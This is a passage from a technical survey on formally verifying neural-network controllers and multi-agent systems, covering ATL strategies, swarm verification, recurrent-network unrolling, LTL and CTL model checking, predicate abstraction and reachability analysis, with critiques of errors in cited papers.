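In the basic version of ATL, every agent sees the complete state and remembers the whole history. Akintunde and colleagues describe their agents as memoryless, with incomplete information and "non-uniform" strategies. A strategy assigns a set of actions to each local state, and "non-uniform" means that the agent may take different actions from this set in situations that look the same to it. Since the set can contain every permitted action, the limit on information has no effect, and each action in the encoding can depend on the full state.

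In the aircraft example, a pilot's local state contains the climb rate and the latest advisory, but not the height of the other aircraft. Suppose two situations look identical to the pilot, but only climbing is safe in one and only descending is safe in the other. ⟨⟨ownship⟩⟩X safe holds in both, although the pilot cannot tell which action to take. A "satisfied" verdict therefore shows that suitable accelerations exist, but a pilot may not have the information to select them. A "not satisfied" verdict is more robust, because a strategy that fails with full information cannot succeed with less.

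A stricter definition would require an agent to take the same action wherever its local state is the same. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) bases strategies on local states in this way, using a probabilistic logic related to ATL. The MILP encoding would then have to link choices in different branches of the tree, which the present rules treat as independent.

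Limited observation makes strategic verification much harder in general. With complete information, checking an ATL formula on a finite-state system takes time proportional to the number of transitions times the formula's length. Alur and colleagues show that the problem becomes undecidable when agents with different partial views have to cooperate and can remember what they saw. If every group in the formula has only one member, the problem is decidable but EXPTIME-complete. These results concern formulas without a step limit.

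Work on probabilistic games faces the same obstacle. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) studies two agents with neural perception and conventional decision-making. It notes that no general algorithms exist for computing strategies when players observe only part of the state. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) seeks equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy, over a limited number of steps.

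### Any number of agents

All these methods require a known number of agents. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, removes this restriction for groups of identical agents, such as robot swarms. A template fixes each agent's network, permitted actions, transition function and initial state. The environment is also fixed, so only the number of agents varies. A specification refers to any m of the agents, for example "any two agents are both alive after k steps on some path".

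A finite check can cover every group size because, after each step, an agent learns which actions occurred but not who performed them or how many agents did. Adding an agent that always copies an existing one therefore makes no difference to the others, so a larger group can reproduce anything a smaller group does.

The method keeps m ordinary agents and replaces all the others with a single "zero-one agent". For each local state, this agent records only whether no agent is in it (0) or at least one is (1). Agents in the same local state may act differently, so one occupied state can lead to several.

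The resulting abstract system includes everything that can happen in groups of more than m agents. It adds no impossible behaviour, because for any step limit, a large enough group can do everything the abstract system does within that limit. The check is therefore exact, though only for specifications that use A alone or E alone:

- For A, the verifier checks the abstract system and the group of exactly m agents. If both satisfy the specification, groups of every size do.
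- For E, it finds the smallest group that can reproduce the abstract system's behaviour up to the step limit, then checks every size from m to that one. Larger groups need no check because they have the same paths available.

The method can also find an emergence threshold, a group size from which the specification always holds.

### The guarding game

The experiments use a game in which a colony needs at least one guard at every step. Each agent starts with three health points and can have at most four. An agent loses two points by guarding and regains one by resting, but if nobody guards, everyone loses three. An agent with no points left dies. A network with two hidden layers of four units, trained in a colony of four agents, takes an agent's health as input and determines whether that agent volunteers to guard. Volunteers may still rest, so the same state can lead to different next states.

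The first specification is that any two agents are both alive after k steps on some path. For k = 2, it holds for every colony of at least two agents. For k = 3, 4 and 5, it fails for a colony of two agents, and the emergence threshold is three.

A hand calculation gives the same result. If two agents take turns guarding, their health goes from 3 and 3 to 1 and 4, then to 2 and 2. At that point, whichever agent guards next would die, and if neither guards, both would die. Three agents can take turns forever, provided the network makes an agent volunteer when its health is 3 or 4.

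The three-agent checks took 0.30, 0.52 and 133.28 seconds for k = 3, 4 and 5. Checking a colony of six directly took 17.58 seconds for k = 3 but exceeded an hour for k = 4 and 5, so the reduction gave results for two cases that the tool could not check directly in that time.

The second specification requires agents to survive on all paths. It fails after one step, because all the volunteers may rest and everyone's health then drops from three to zero. VENMAS still took more than an hour on the abstract system in four of twelve runs. The template is also tiny, with health a whole number from 0 to 4. The definitions allow real-valued private states, but recording which local states are occupied would be much harder if there were many local states.

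The agents make all the choices in this game, so "on some path" means that the whole colony can survive by cooperating, not that a few agents can ensure survival whatever the rest do. Kouvaros and colleagues leave such strategic specifications to future work, although they cite a 2016 method by Kouvaros and Lomuscio that handles ATL for any number of agents without neural networks.

### Work since 2025

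Recent research has mostly advanced strategic verification and neural verification separately. In *ATL*AS*, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) present a model checker for ATL*, a more expressive version of ATL that allows a whole linear-time formula after each group quantifier. The checker was faster than earlier tools on infinite paths, and faster still on finite ones. They tested it on synthetic benchmarks and a cybersecurity scenario, but not on neural controllers. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* covers several neural agents, but its linear-time specifications cannot express what a group can enforce.

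*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) calls ATL* the dominant specification language of multi-agent verification tools, but it checks individual messages while the agents negotiate, because full model checking would be impractical at the scale and speed of a live system. No published successor appears to have extended the exact MILP method to agents that must choose their actions using only what they can observe.

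## Agents with memory and specifications without a time limit

The neural networks so far have been feed-forward, so their output depends only on the current input. A recurrent neural network (RNN) also has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and uses again at the next. In the simple version that Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, learned to verify, the update is

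hₜ = ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ),

where xₜ is the input at step t and training has fixed the matrices W and U. The hidden state h starts at zero, and a final layer computes the action from hₜ.

Some tasks require memory. Suppose a robot has to visit a charging point and then return to its starting position. It may pass the same spot on the way out and on the way back, and the right action there depends on whether it has already charged. This is why *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses recurrent controllers. Memory also helps when a controller observes only part of the environment, for example by letting it estimate a speed from two successive positions.

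With a recurrent controller, what can happen next depends on both the environment's state x and the controller's hidden state h, so the verifier has to treat the two together as the state of the system. This can add many real variables, such as 64 for a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units each. Unlike a position or an angle, these variables have no physical limits to bound them.

### Unrolling the network

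The 2019 method avoids recurrence by turning the RNN into a feed-forward network. After three steps, for example, the hidden state is

h₃ = ReLU(W ReLU(W ReLU(U x₁) + U x₂) + U x₃).

A feed-forward network that receives all three inputs at once can compute this. Existing methods for feed-forward networks then apply, as long as the specification has a step limit.

Later inputs must be carried forward to the layers where they are used. The "input on start" version multiplies every input by U at the beginning and passes the results along, while "input on demand" passes the original inputs along. The second version is smaller if an input contains fewer numbers than the hidden state. In both versions, the units that pass values along must not apply a ReLU, because that would change negative values to zero.

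In both versions, the program grows with the cube of the number of steps, because at every step t the verifier adds a new unrolled network that recomputes the hidden state starting from the first observation. That network has t + 1 layers and carries up to t waiting inputs through them, so its size grows roughly with t². The published variable counts fit cubic growth exactly, rising from 273 at one step to 4,970 at eight steps for input on demand, and from 273 to 11,130 for input on start.

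Akintunde and colleagues implemented this method in a tool called RNSVerify and tested it on a pendulum in a deterministic environment. The controller had 16 hidden units and could apply a force of −1 or 1. For eight steps, input on start took between 240 and 693 seconds, and input on demand took about 0.7 seconds. In one counterexample, the pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the controller pushes it over by applying −1 three times in a row.

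### Carrying the hidden state forward

Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, keep the hidden state as a set of variables and add one copy of the network per step. They do not need to recompute the hidden state because the program already contains its value from the previous step. They also allow non-deterministic environments.

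Their paper includes the first sound check that a recurrent agent stays safe with no limit on the number of steps. The check collects every action the network could take while the environment is in the safe set, then tests whether any of these actions could lead from any safe state to an unsafe one. This test is demanding because the safe set itself has to be an inductive invariant, and because the check also combines actions with states in which the network would never choose them. It would fail to verify the earlier example of a counter that the controller resets at 3, because it would also consider increasing the counter at 3.

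*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, extends this work to several recurrent agents and to all of LTL. The formulas use linear inequalities on the environment's state. The researchers combine three techniques to check a formula with a step limit.

**Bound propagation through time** computes lower and upper bounds for every component of x and h, one step at a time. It is fast but over-approximates, so it can prove a claim but cannot refute one. Recurrence can make the bounds much looser. In the paper's example network, the output z is always 0 and the update is zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁). Bound propagation does not track the relation between y₁ and y₂, so it allows their difference to be as high as 1. This error is added to the bound on z at every step, so after k steps the upper bound is k.

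The printed algorithm also contains a mistake that could make it unsound. To check c · x ≤ d, it tests only the point where all variables are at their lower bounds and the point where all are at their upper bounds. For x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5 with both variables between 0 and 1, the left side is 0 at both points, but it is 1 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, which violates the inequality. A correct test uses the upper bound for each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound for each with a negative one.

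**Recursive MILP** is exact. It represents the environment's state and the hidden state at every step, so the number of variables grows only linearly with the number of steps. To check an inequality e ≤ d, the solver maximises e and compares the result with d. The program therefore does not need the constraint e > d, which avoids the difficulty with strict inequalities in the bounded CTL encoding.

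Adaptive splitting, described earlier, uses the bounds to simplify the MILP without changing its answer. In the experiments, the tool tries bound propagation first and solves the MILP with adaptive splitting if the bounds are inconclusive.

### Formulas with a step limit

The paper proves that verification is decidable for formulas with a step limit, and undecidable in general because RNNs can simulate Turing machines.

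The decidability proof has a gap. It derives the verdict on a combined formula from separate verdicts on its parts, which doesn't work for "or". Some paths may satisfy only the first part and others only the second, as in the earlier example where every path was "outside" at step 1 or step 2 but not all at the same step. The theorem is still true, because a single MILP can represent a whole path and search for one that violates both parts.

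There is also a mistake in the definition of the bounded until. The formula ψ U≤ᵏ φ should mean that φ holds within k steps and ψ holds until then. Writing Xⁱ for "after i steps", the correct expansion for k = 2 is

φ ∨ (ψ ∧ X¹φ) ∨ (ψ ∧ X¹ψ ∧ X²φ).

"ψ until φ within k steps" is the disjunction, for i from 0 to k, of "Xⁱφ, and Xʲψ for every j below i". The paper's definition swaps φ and ψ, although a later proof has them in the right order. With the swapped definition, "safe until goal" would hold for any system that starts in a safe state, even if it never reached the goal.

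### Three routes without a step limit

The researchers use three methods for formulas without a step limit, and each may end without an answer. The table shows what each method can establish. "ψ releases φ" means φ must hold up to and including the first step at which ψ holds, or forever if ψ never holds.

| Method | Always φ | Eventually φ | ψ until φ | ψ releases φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain unrolling | refute | prove | prove or refute | prove or refute |
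| Lasso search | – | refute | refute | refute |
| Inductive invariant | prove | refute | refute | prove |

Plain unrolling here means checking the system for a fixed number of steps k. If every path reaches the goal within k steps, "eventually goal" is true. If some path becomes unsafe within k steps, "always safe" is false.

A lasso is a path that returns to an earlier state and can therefore repeat forever. If the lasso never reaches the goal, "eventually goal" is false. In the earlier one-dimensional system, the environment can keep the state at 0.5 by choosing the disturbance +0.5 every time, which refutes "eventually x < 0". A lasso is only one path, so it cannot prove a claim about all paths.

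For a recurrent agent, a lasso must repeat the hidden state as well as the environment state. This can be a severe restriction when states are real-valued. A system that starts at x = 1 and halves x at every step never reaches 0 and never repeats a state, so no lasso can refute "eventually x ≤ 0". The inductive invariant x > 0 can, since it holds at the start and halving preserves it.

The pseudo-code for the lasso search is also incorrect. It checks whether the sets of states reachable at two different steps overlap, but the states in the overlap may belong to different paths. Suppose x starts between 0 and 1 and increases by 0.5 at every step. The sets for the first two steps overlap, so the algorithm would refute "eventually x > 10", although every path satisfies it. A MILP that requires two states of the same path to be equal would avoid this mistake. The actual tool may use such a MILP,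 because its searches in the pendulum experiment all ran for at least 13 steps, and overlapping sets would probably have stopped them much sooner.

To find an inductive invariant, the researchers search in two directions:

- The minimal search starts with the initial states and adds their successors until a step produces no new states.
- The maximal search starts with all possible states, initial or not, and computes where they can be after one step, two steps and so on. It succeeds when all these states satisfy φ. The verifier then only has to check the earlier steps from the real initial states.

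Each search can succeed where the other fails. In the one-dimensional system, the minimal search for a proof of "always x ≤ 1" never ends, because the environment can keep pushing the state to new negative values. The maximal search needs one step, because the next state is at most 0.5 whatever the current state. For a system whose state never changes, the minimal search succeeds immediately, while the maximal search makes no progress.

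Testing whether a step produces new states is harder than an ordinary MILP check because the verifier has to find a state and show that none of the earlier paths reaches it. The test is easy with boxes from bound propagation, but the boxes may keep growing even if the true set of reachable states does not.

### Experiments

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* reports experiments in three environments from the Gymnasium library and one from PettingZoo, a similar library for multi-agent environments. The environments have nonlinear dynamics, so the researchers verified piecewise-linear approximations. They used a 16-core workstation and a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

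In Cart Pole, the controller has to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The specification requires the pole's angle to stay at or below a limit ε and the cart to stay within 1 unit of the centre forever. These are the times in seconds for a search of up to nine steps:

| Recurrent units | ε = π/40 | ε = π/30 | ε = π/20 | ε = π/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
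| 32 | 41.3 | time-out | 7,571.2 | time-out |
| two layers of 16 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 9.3 | 11.7 |

The researchers report that the smallest network violates all four specifications, and that the network with two layers satisfies them all.

Some of these results are doubtful. For the 32-unit network, the tool found an invariant for π/40, the strictest limit. This should also settle the other three cases, but two of them timed out. The search for π/20 stopped at step 8 without an invariant, which under the algorithm means it found a violation. The π/40 and π/20 results cannot both be right for the same system.

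Three of the proofs for the two-layer network, which come from the maximal search after one step, are also hard to explain. That search starts with every possible state, including a cart at rest 4.8 units from the centre, and such a cart cannot get within 1 unit of the centre in one step. The proofs could be valid only if the researchers used a smaller set of states than they describe. The printed formula also limits the angle on one side only, so a pole that fell the other way would satisfy it.

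In the pendulum experiment, the controller must eventually swing the pendulum up, with no deadline. The researchers tried four target heights and searched up to 20 steps. With 10 recurrent units, the searches took 32 to 183 seconds. With 20 units, they took 2,156 to 6,903 seconds. With two layers of 10 units, one search took 8,626 seconds and the other three timed out. Bound propagation alone settled none of the cases.

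Lunar Lander provides the comparison with earlier tools. A network with two recurrent layers of 32 units has to land a spacecraft in an unpredictable wind. The specification requires the craft's tilt to be less than a given angle after t steps. These are the times in seconds for an angle of π/20:

| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Recursive MILP (2023) | Combined method (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 6.7 | less than 0.1 |
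| 3 | 437.1 | 27.1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 7,972.0 | 80.4 | 49.6 |
| 8 | time-out | 393.9 | 287.4 |
| 10 | time-out | 2,241.2 | 553.3 |

At five steps, the combined method was about 150 to 170 times as fast as unrolling, depending on the angle. The paper also claims that it is around ten times as fast as the 2023 method for larger numbers of steps, but the table doesn't support this. At ten steps, it was only 3.5 to 4 times as fast as the 2023 method. It was more than ten times as fast only in some runs of up to three steps, where bound propagation was enough on its own.

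The PettingZoo experiment, Simple Spread, has two or four agents that should spread out over the same number of landmarks. Each agent's network has two recurrent layers of eight units. The researchers checked two nested formulas about the first agent, with limits of up to nine steps on each operator:

- It reaches a landmark and then stays at one ("eventually always").
- It keeps coming back to a landmark ("always eventually").

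Verification time grew almost exponentially with the limit. According to the paper, the first formula holds and the second fails. This is impossible because, with equal limits on all the operators, an agent that reaches a landmark and stays there also satisfies the second formula. The researchers probably swapped the two labels. If so, the agent keeps returning to a landmark but does not stay.

These were the only nested specifications in the experiments, and they had step limits. The paper's methods for nested formulas without such limits are therefore largely untested.

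### Could the same constraints handle "on some path"?

LTL cannot express AG EF recovered (recovery always remains possible), so the methods above cannot verify it, with or without memory.

The bounded CTL encodings apply unchanged to agents with memory if the environment has finitely many responses and the formula has a step limit. The controller can output its next hidden state as part of its action, and the environment can copy it into the next state, much as the VerticalCAS model stores the previous advisory. All successors of a state share the same hidden state, because the network computes it before the environment responds.

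The encodings do not work for continuous regions of next states, which *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* also allows. Refuting an "on some path" claim would require a copy of the constraints for every successor, and a continuous region contains infinitely many successors.

With finite branching, an inductive invariant could remove the overall step limit from some of these claims. A verifier that has found an invariant describable by linear constraints could use it as the set of initial states and check EFᵏ recovered with the bounded CTL encoding. If the check succeeds, recovery within k steps is possible from every state the system can reach. No published tool appears to work this way.

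This approach requires a single k that works everywhere, which may not exist. In the one-dimensional system, the environment can always bring the state back above 0.25 by choosing +0.5 often enough, but this takes 21 steps from −10, and more from lower states. A proof without a step limit needs a measure of the distance to recovery and must show that at least one response always reduces it.

One option is to learn such measures. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes research that trains neural networks to serve as proof certificates. The networks learn from samples of the system's behaviour, and an SMT solver then checks the conditions for a valid proof using the full model. The approach covers general temporal specifications, but it focuses on stochastic systems, so it does not directly address path quantifiers.

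*Branching Bisimulation Learning* (2025) comes closer. It presents an algorithm for checking infinite-state systems with bounded branching against CTL* specifications that don't use the "next" operator. CTL* includes both LTL and CTL. Without "next", the logic cannot count steps, but it can still express AG EF recovered. A branching bisimulation groups states whose possible futures match, including the choices that remain open along the way, so a model checker can work with the groups instead of the individual states.

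The paper's definitions require a countable set of states, such as the whole numbers or floating-point numbers. The real numbers are uncountable, so the method does not directly cover the real-valued models here. No published work appears to have applied the method to a neural controller, where the solver would also have to handle the network.

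## Finite-state models and existing model checkers

Specifications without a step limit are undecidable because real-valued states can hold unlimited information. If a system has only finitely many states, an algorithm can check any CTL formula on it without a step limit, including AG EF recovered. Model checkers such as NuSMV and its successor nuXmv do this. To use one on a neural controller, an engineer has to replace the real-valued system with a finite model and then determine what a result for the model implies about the original system.

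### Checking CTL on a finite graph

A model checker works through a formula from the inside out and finds the set of states where each part holds. For AG EF goal, it finds the goal states, then the states where EF goal holds, and finally those where the whole formula holds. *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions*, a set of lecture slides, credits this algorithm to Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1983).

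To compute EF goal, a model checker starts with the set of goal states and adds every state with at least one successor in the set. It repeats this until a round adds nothing, and the resulting set is called a fixed point. With n states, this takes at most n rounds.

For the sample FrozenLake controller, whose possible moves an earlier table listed, the set grows like this:

| Round | Tiles in the set |
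|---|---|
| start | 9 (goal) |
| 1 | 6, 8, 9 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 |

The fifth round adds nothing, so EF goal holds on every tile the player can reach. For AG, the checker starts with all states where the inner formula holds and repeatedly removes any state with a successor outside the set. Here it removes nothing, so AG EF goal holds for an unlimited number of steps.

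To check AF goal, the checker starts with the goal, tile 9, and adds a state only if all its successors are already in the set. Tiles 6 and 8 both have successors other than the goal, so the set never grows, and AF goal fails in the start state.

On an infinite state space, the computation may never end. In the one-dimensional system, where the controller cancels positive states and the environment adds ±0.5, the set for EF(x > 0.25) grows to x > −0.25, then to x > −0.75, and so on.

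### Behavior trees that call a network

Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification*, use nuXmv to check controllers that combine neural networks with a behavior tree. Game developers invented behavior trees to control characters, and they are now popular in robotics. At each time step, called a tick, the root of the tree becomes active and passes control down to the leaves. A leaf tests a condition or performs an action, then returns "success", "failure" or "running". The inner nodes determine which leaves run:

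- A sequence node runs its children in order until one fails.
- A selector node runs its children in order until one succeeds.

Both also stop when a child returns "running". In a neuro-symbolic behavior tree, at least one leaf calls a neural network to determine what the leaf returns or to set a variable.

One of their examples is a drone that flies to targets on a grid with obstacles. The tree first checks whether the drone needs a new target and requests one if so. Otherwise, it calls a network that takes the positions of the drone and the target and returns a direction or "no action".

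BehaVerify translates a description of a behavior tree and its environment into a nuXmv model. It accepts specifications written as invariants (conditions that must hold in every reachable state), LTL formulas or CTL formulas. According to the thesis *On Behavior Trees and their Verification*, it can also generate Python or Haskell code from the same description.

The researchers compared two ways of putting the network into the model:

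- The fixed-point encoding makes nuXmv calculate the network's output, with every weight stored as a whole number. With three decimal places, for example, 1.5 × 0.32 becomes 1500 × 320 = 480,000, and dropping the last three digits gives 480, which stands for 0.48. (The tool uses binary digits.) The user has to allow enough digits to prevent overflow.
- The table encoding runs the network on every possible input in advance and gives nuXmv a lookup table of the results.

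They also tried floating-point arithmetic, but it was too slow.

### The grid world and ACAS Xu

For the drone, Serbinowska and colleagues checked an invariant and a CTL formula:

- The drone is never in an obstacle.
- AG(target in an obstacle ∨ AF target reached).

On a small grid, with a network of 300 neurons, the fixed-point encoding took about 153 seconds for the invariant and 154 for the CTL formula. The table encoding took 0.07 and 0.19 seconds, and its speed doesn't depend on the network's size because nuXmv only receives the inputs and outputs. With faulty networks, nuXmv found a path on which the drone hits an obstacle and another on which it gets stuck.

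A larger grid has 6,250,000 combinations of drone and target positions. With the table encoding, nuXmv proved the invariant in 29 seconds, but the researchers stopped the CTL check after an hour. This CTL formula uses only the "on all paths" quantifier, A, and is equivalent to an LTL formula. The experiments therefore don't show how long an "on some path" claim would take to check, although BehaVerify accepts such claims.

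The second example is part of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The full system has 45 networks. The researchers assumed that both aircraft fly at the same altitude, which leaves five networks, one for each previous advisory. Each network has five inputs (the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and six hidden layers of 50 neurons.

In the first model, the inputs are whole numbers within narrow ranges. The smallest version allows 51 distances around 10,000 feet and between three and six values for each other input. The researchers checked six invariants about single advisories, such as "if the previous advisory was a weak right turn, so is the next". Five were true and one was false. These are the times in seconds:

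| Possible inputs | Translation | Building the model | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,524 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 109,989 | 9.2 | 20.6 | 12.2 |
| 456,775 | 38.3 | 115.3 | stopped after 10 minutes |

The largest version has far fewer inputs than the large grid world but was much harder. The researchers suspect this is because the model contains five tables of 456,775 entries each that all affect the same variable.

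They also built a closed-loop model and proved, in a total of 51 seconds, that the distance between the aircraft is at least 200 at every check. They describe this as a proof of concept. The model rounds positions heavily, lets aircraft change direction instantly and checks the distance only every six seconds, so a collision between checks would go unnoticed. If the distance is in feet, as elsewhere in the paper, 200 is also below the 500-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Bak and Tran's finding that the compressed system is unsafe.

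### Grouping states by inequalities

A lookup table needs an entry for every possible input, which is impractical for many systems and impossible for real-valued ones. Predicate abstraction instead uses a chosen list of inequalities, called predicates, and groups together the states that satisfy the same ones. With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ groups, so the model is finite even if the states are real-valued.

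In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) applied this idea to learned controllers, which they call policies. Their finite model has a move from group G to group H if the closed loop can go from some state in G to some state in H. To find these moves, a solver searches for a state in G where the controller chooses a particular action and that action can lead to a state in H. Each search needs only one copy of the network, whereas a bounded encoding needs one for every step. If no sequence of moves leads from a group with an initial state to a group with an unsafe state, the system is safe for any number of steps.

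Users had to supply the predicates themselves, which adds considerably to the work, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated this step by adapting a technique from conventional model checking. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* describes the original technique and an implementation based on NuSMV. The algorithm starts with a very coarse grouping and makes it finer whenever it finds a path through the groups that the real system cannot follow, called a spurious path.

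Suppose x > 1 is unsafe in the one-dimensional system. Without predicates, all states are in one group, which contains both initial and unsafe states, so the model appears unsafe from the start. But no initial state is above 1, so the algorithm adds the predicate x > 1, which splits the states into two groups. The group x ≤ 1 is the inductive invariant from earlier sections, so no move leads from it to the unsafe group.

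One reason a longer path may be spurious is that the environment's moves don't fit together. For example, the system may be able to go from G to H and from H to K, but only by arriving at one state in H and leaving from another. The algorithm then adds predicates that trace the failed condition back along the path.

The other reason is that the moves fit together, but at some state s the controller chooses a different action from the one the path requires. The group containing s must also contain a state w where the controller does choose that action. The algorithm adds inequalities that separate s from w, such as x < 5 if x is 3 at s and 5 at w. Every refinement splits at least one group, so with finitely many states the algorithm eventually reaches a definite answer, given enough time and memory.

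### Comparison with nuXmv

Vinzent and colleagues tested the refinement method on 27 networks, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. The tasks were stacking blocks, solving a sliding-tile puzzle and delivering packages by truck. All state variables were whole numbers within fixed limits. For comparison, the researchers wrote each network as constraints in nuXmv's input language and ran six of nuXmv's algorithms. The time limit was 12 hours.

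| Result | Predicate abstraction | nuXmv (any algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | 14 | 0 |
| Found unsafe | 6 | 6 |
| No answer | 7 | 21 |

Five of the six nuXmv algorithms can in principle prove safety, but none did so here. On three of the six unsafe networks, nuXmv's best algorithm was 10 to 22 times as fast as predicate abstraction. Predicate abstraction was 11 to 190 times as fast on the other three, all from the truck task. Every violation occurred within four steps, which favours algorithms that search a few steps ahead.

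Safety proofs took between 9 seconds and almost 12 hours, and the method rarely handled more than about 80 predicates. The comparison didn't include lookup tables like BehaVerify's, which might have helped nuXmv on the smaller tasks.

Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, extended the method to real-valued states. They checked whether a robot with distance sensors ever drives into an obstacle that starts K steps away. For one neural controller, they proved safety, and the time this took did not increase with K. nuXmv ran out of time or memory in every case. They also trained sets of decision trees to imitate the neural controllers, and these were usually much faster to verify.

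All these results concern safety on every path. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended the method to environments with known probabilities, to determine whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state is below a given limit.

### When a verdict carries over to real values

A finite model may leave out some of the real system's states or responses. BehaVerify's first ACAS Xu model covers only whole-number inputs, so its results don't apply to the values in between, where a network may give a different advisory. VerticalCAS has similar gaps because it allows only three pilot accelerations. Rounding the state after every step, as in the closed-loop ACAS Xu model, can both remove real paths and add false ones, so neither a proof nor a counterexample carries over to the real system without further argument.

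Predicate abstraction over-approximates the system, so the finite model has every path of the real system and may have extra ones. *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* (Grumberg) shows how to build abstract models so that any formula containing only A quantifiers that holds in the model also holds in the real system. The table shows which verdicts carry over for formulas that contain only A or only E. The second row assumes that the model keeps all initial states.

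| Finite model | A claim holds | A claim fails | E claim holds | E claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of states (may add paths) | carries over | uncertain | uncertain | carries over |
| Selected environment responses (may remove paths) | uncertain | carries over | carries over | uncertain |

In the one-dimensional system, an extra path in the model can give a wrong result. After the first step, x is always a multiple of 0.5, so it is never between 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose one group contains all negative states and another contains the states between 0.2 and 0.3. Because the state −0.25 can move to 0.25, the model includes a move from the first group to the second. The model therefore contains a path on which x is between 0.2 and 0.3 after the first step, although the real system never reaches −0.25.

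Refinement would never remove this error. Separating −0.25 from the other negative states leaves a longer false path that starts at −0.75, and each further separation leaves a longer one still. Refinement is guaranteed to reach a definite answer only for systems with finitely many states.

In *Trainify*, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022) restrict their specifications to CTL formulas with only A quantifiers, partly because abstraction preserves A claims. They divide the state space into boxes and train the network to take a box as its input instead of an exact state. The controller then chooses the same action everywhere in a box, so its decisions cannot cause spurious paths. If a specification fails, the method splits the boxes in the counterexample and continues training.

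For a mixed claim such as AG EF recovered, neither verdict from a grouped model is reliable. A proof may depend on a path to recovery that exists only in the grouped model, and a counterexample may depend on a similarly false path to a state from which recovery is impossible. To prove the EF part, a checker could use only moves from G to H for which every state in G has a successor in H, though none of the tools described here does this. With finite branching, a solver could check such a move by searching for a state in G that has no successor in H, which still requires only one copy of the network.

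Even with such moves, a finite model cannot prove every true claim. In the one-dimensional system, EF(x ≥ 0) holds everywhere because the environment can keep adding 0.5. But when a finite list of inequalities on x divides the states into groups, the lowest group has no lower limit, and only its highest states can leave it in one step. The model therefore has no move out of that group that works for every state in it, so it cannot prove the claim. Dams and Namjoshi (2004) showed that several well-known kinds of abstraction are incomplete for E claims and for claims that mix A and E.

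## Nonlinear dynamics, reachable sets and signal temporal logic

The exact MILP encoding needs a piecewise-linear environment, and few physical systems are piecewise linear. A car's x-coordinate, for example, changes at a rate equal to its speed times the cosine of its heading. For such systems, a verifier can compute sets that are guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. This builds the approximation error into the analysis, so it doesn't have to be bounded separately.

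### Enclosing the reachable states

The verifier starts with a simple shape, such as a box, that contains all initial states. At each step, it bounds the actions the network can return for states in the shape, bounds the effect of the dynamics, and encloses all possible next states in a new shape. If no shape touches the unsafe region, every path is safe up to the last step.

The verifier handles nonlinear terms by bounding them. For x between 0 and 1, for example, sin x lies between the lines 0.841x and 0.841x + 0.061. The verifier allows every value between these lines, including the true one. Splitting the range at 0.5 and drawing new lines for each half reduces the gap to about 0.01 on the left and 0.02 on the right, but doubles the number of cases.

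The errors grow from step to step. Suppose the dynamics rotate the state (x, y) by 45 degrees around the origin at every step, and the initial states fill a square with sides of length 2, centred on the origin. After one step, the true set is the same square standing on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of 2.83. The next step rotates this whole box, including corners that the system never reaches, so the new box is larger by another factor of √2. After eight steps, the true set is the original square again, but the box has sides of 32. Shapes that can tilt, such as the zonotopes used by the tool CORA, reduce this growth, known as the wrapping effect, but require more computation per step.

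In continuous time, the verifier computes a shape for each short time interval that contains every state the system can reach during the interval, not only at its end. A proof based on this tube of shapes therefore also covers the moments between controller updates. One way to include the network, described in *ReachNN* (2019), is to approximate it with a polynomial, bound the approximation error, and pass both to Flow*, a tool that encloses the solutions of differential equations.

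### Signal temporal logic and its score

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes a signal, meaning one or more real-valued quantities that change over time. Its operators carry time intervals. G[a,b] φ requires φ to hold at all times from a to b, and F[a,b] φ requires it to hold at some time in that interval. Besides true or false, STL can assign a formula a score, which researchers call its robustness. The version below is the one that Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, use for signals in discrete steps:

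| Formula | Score at step k |
|---|---|
| e ≥ 0 | the value of e at step k |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two scores |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest score of φ from step k + a to step k + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest score of φ from step k + a to step k + b |

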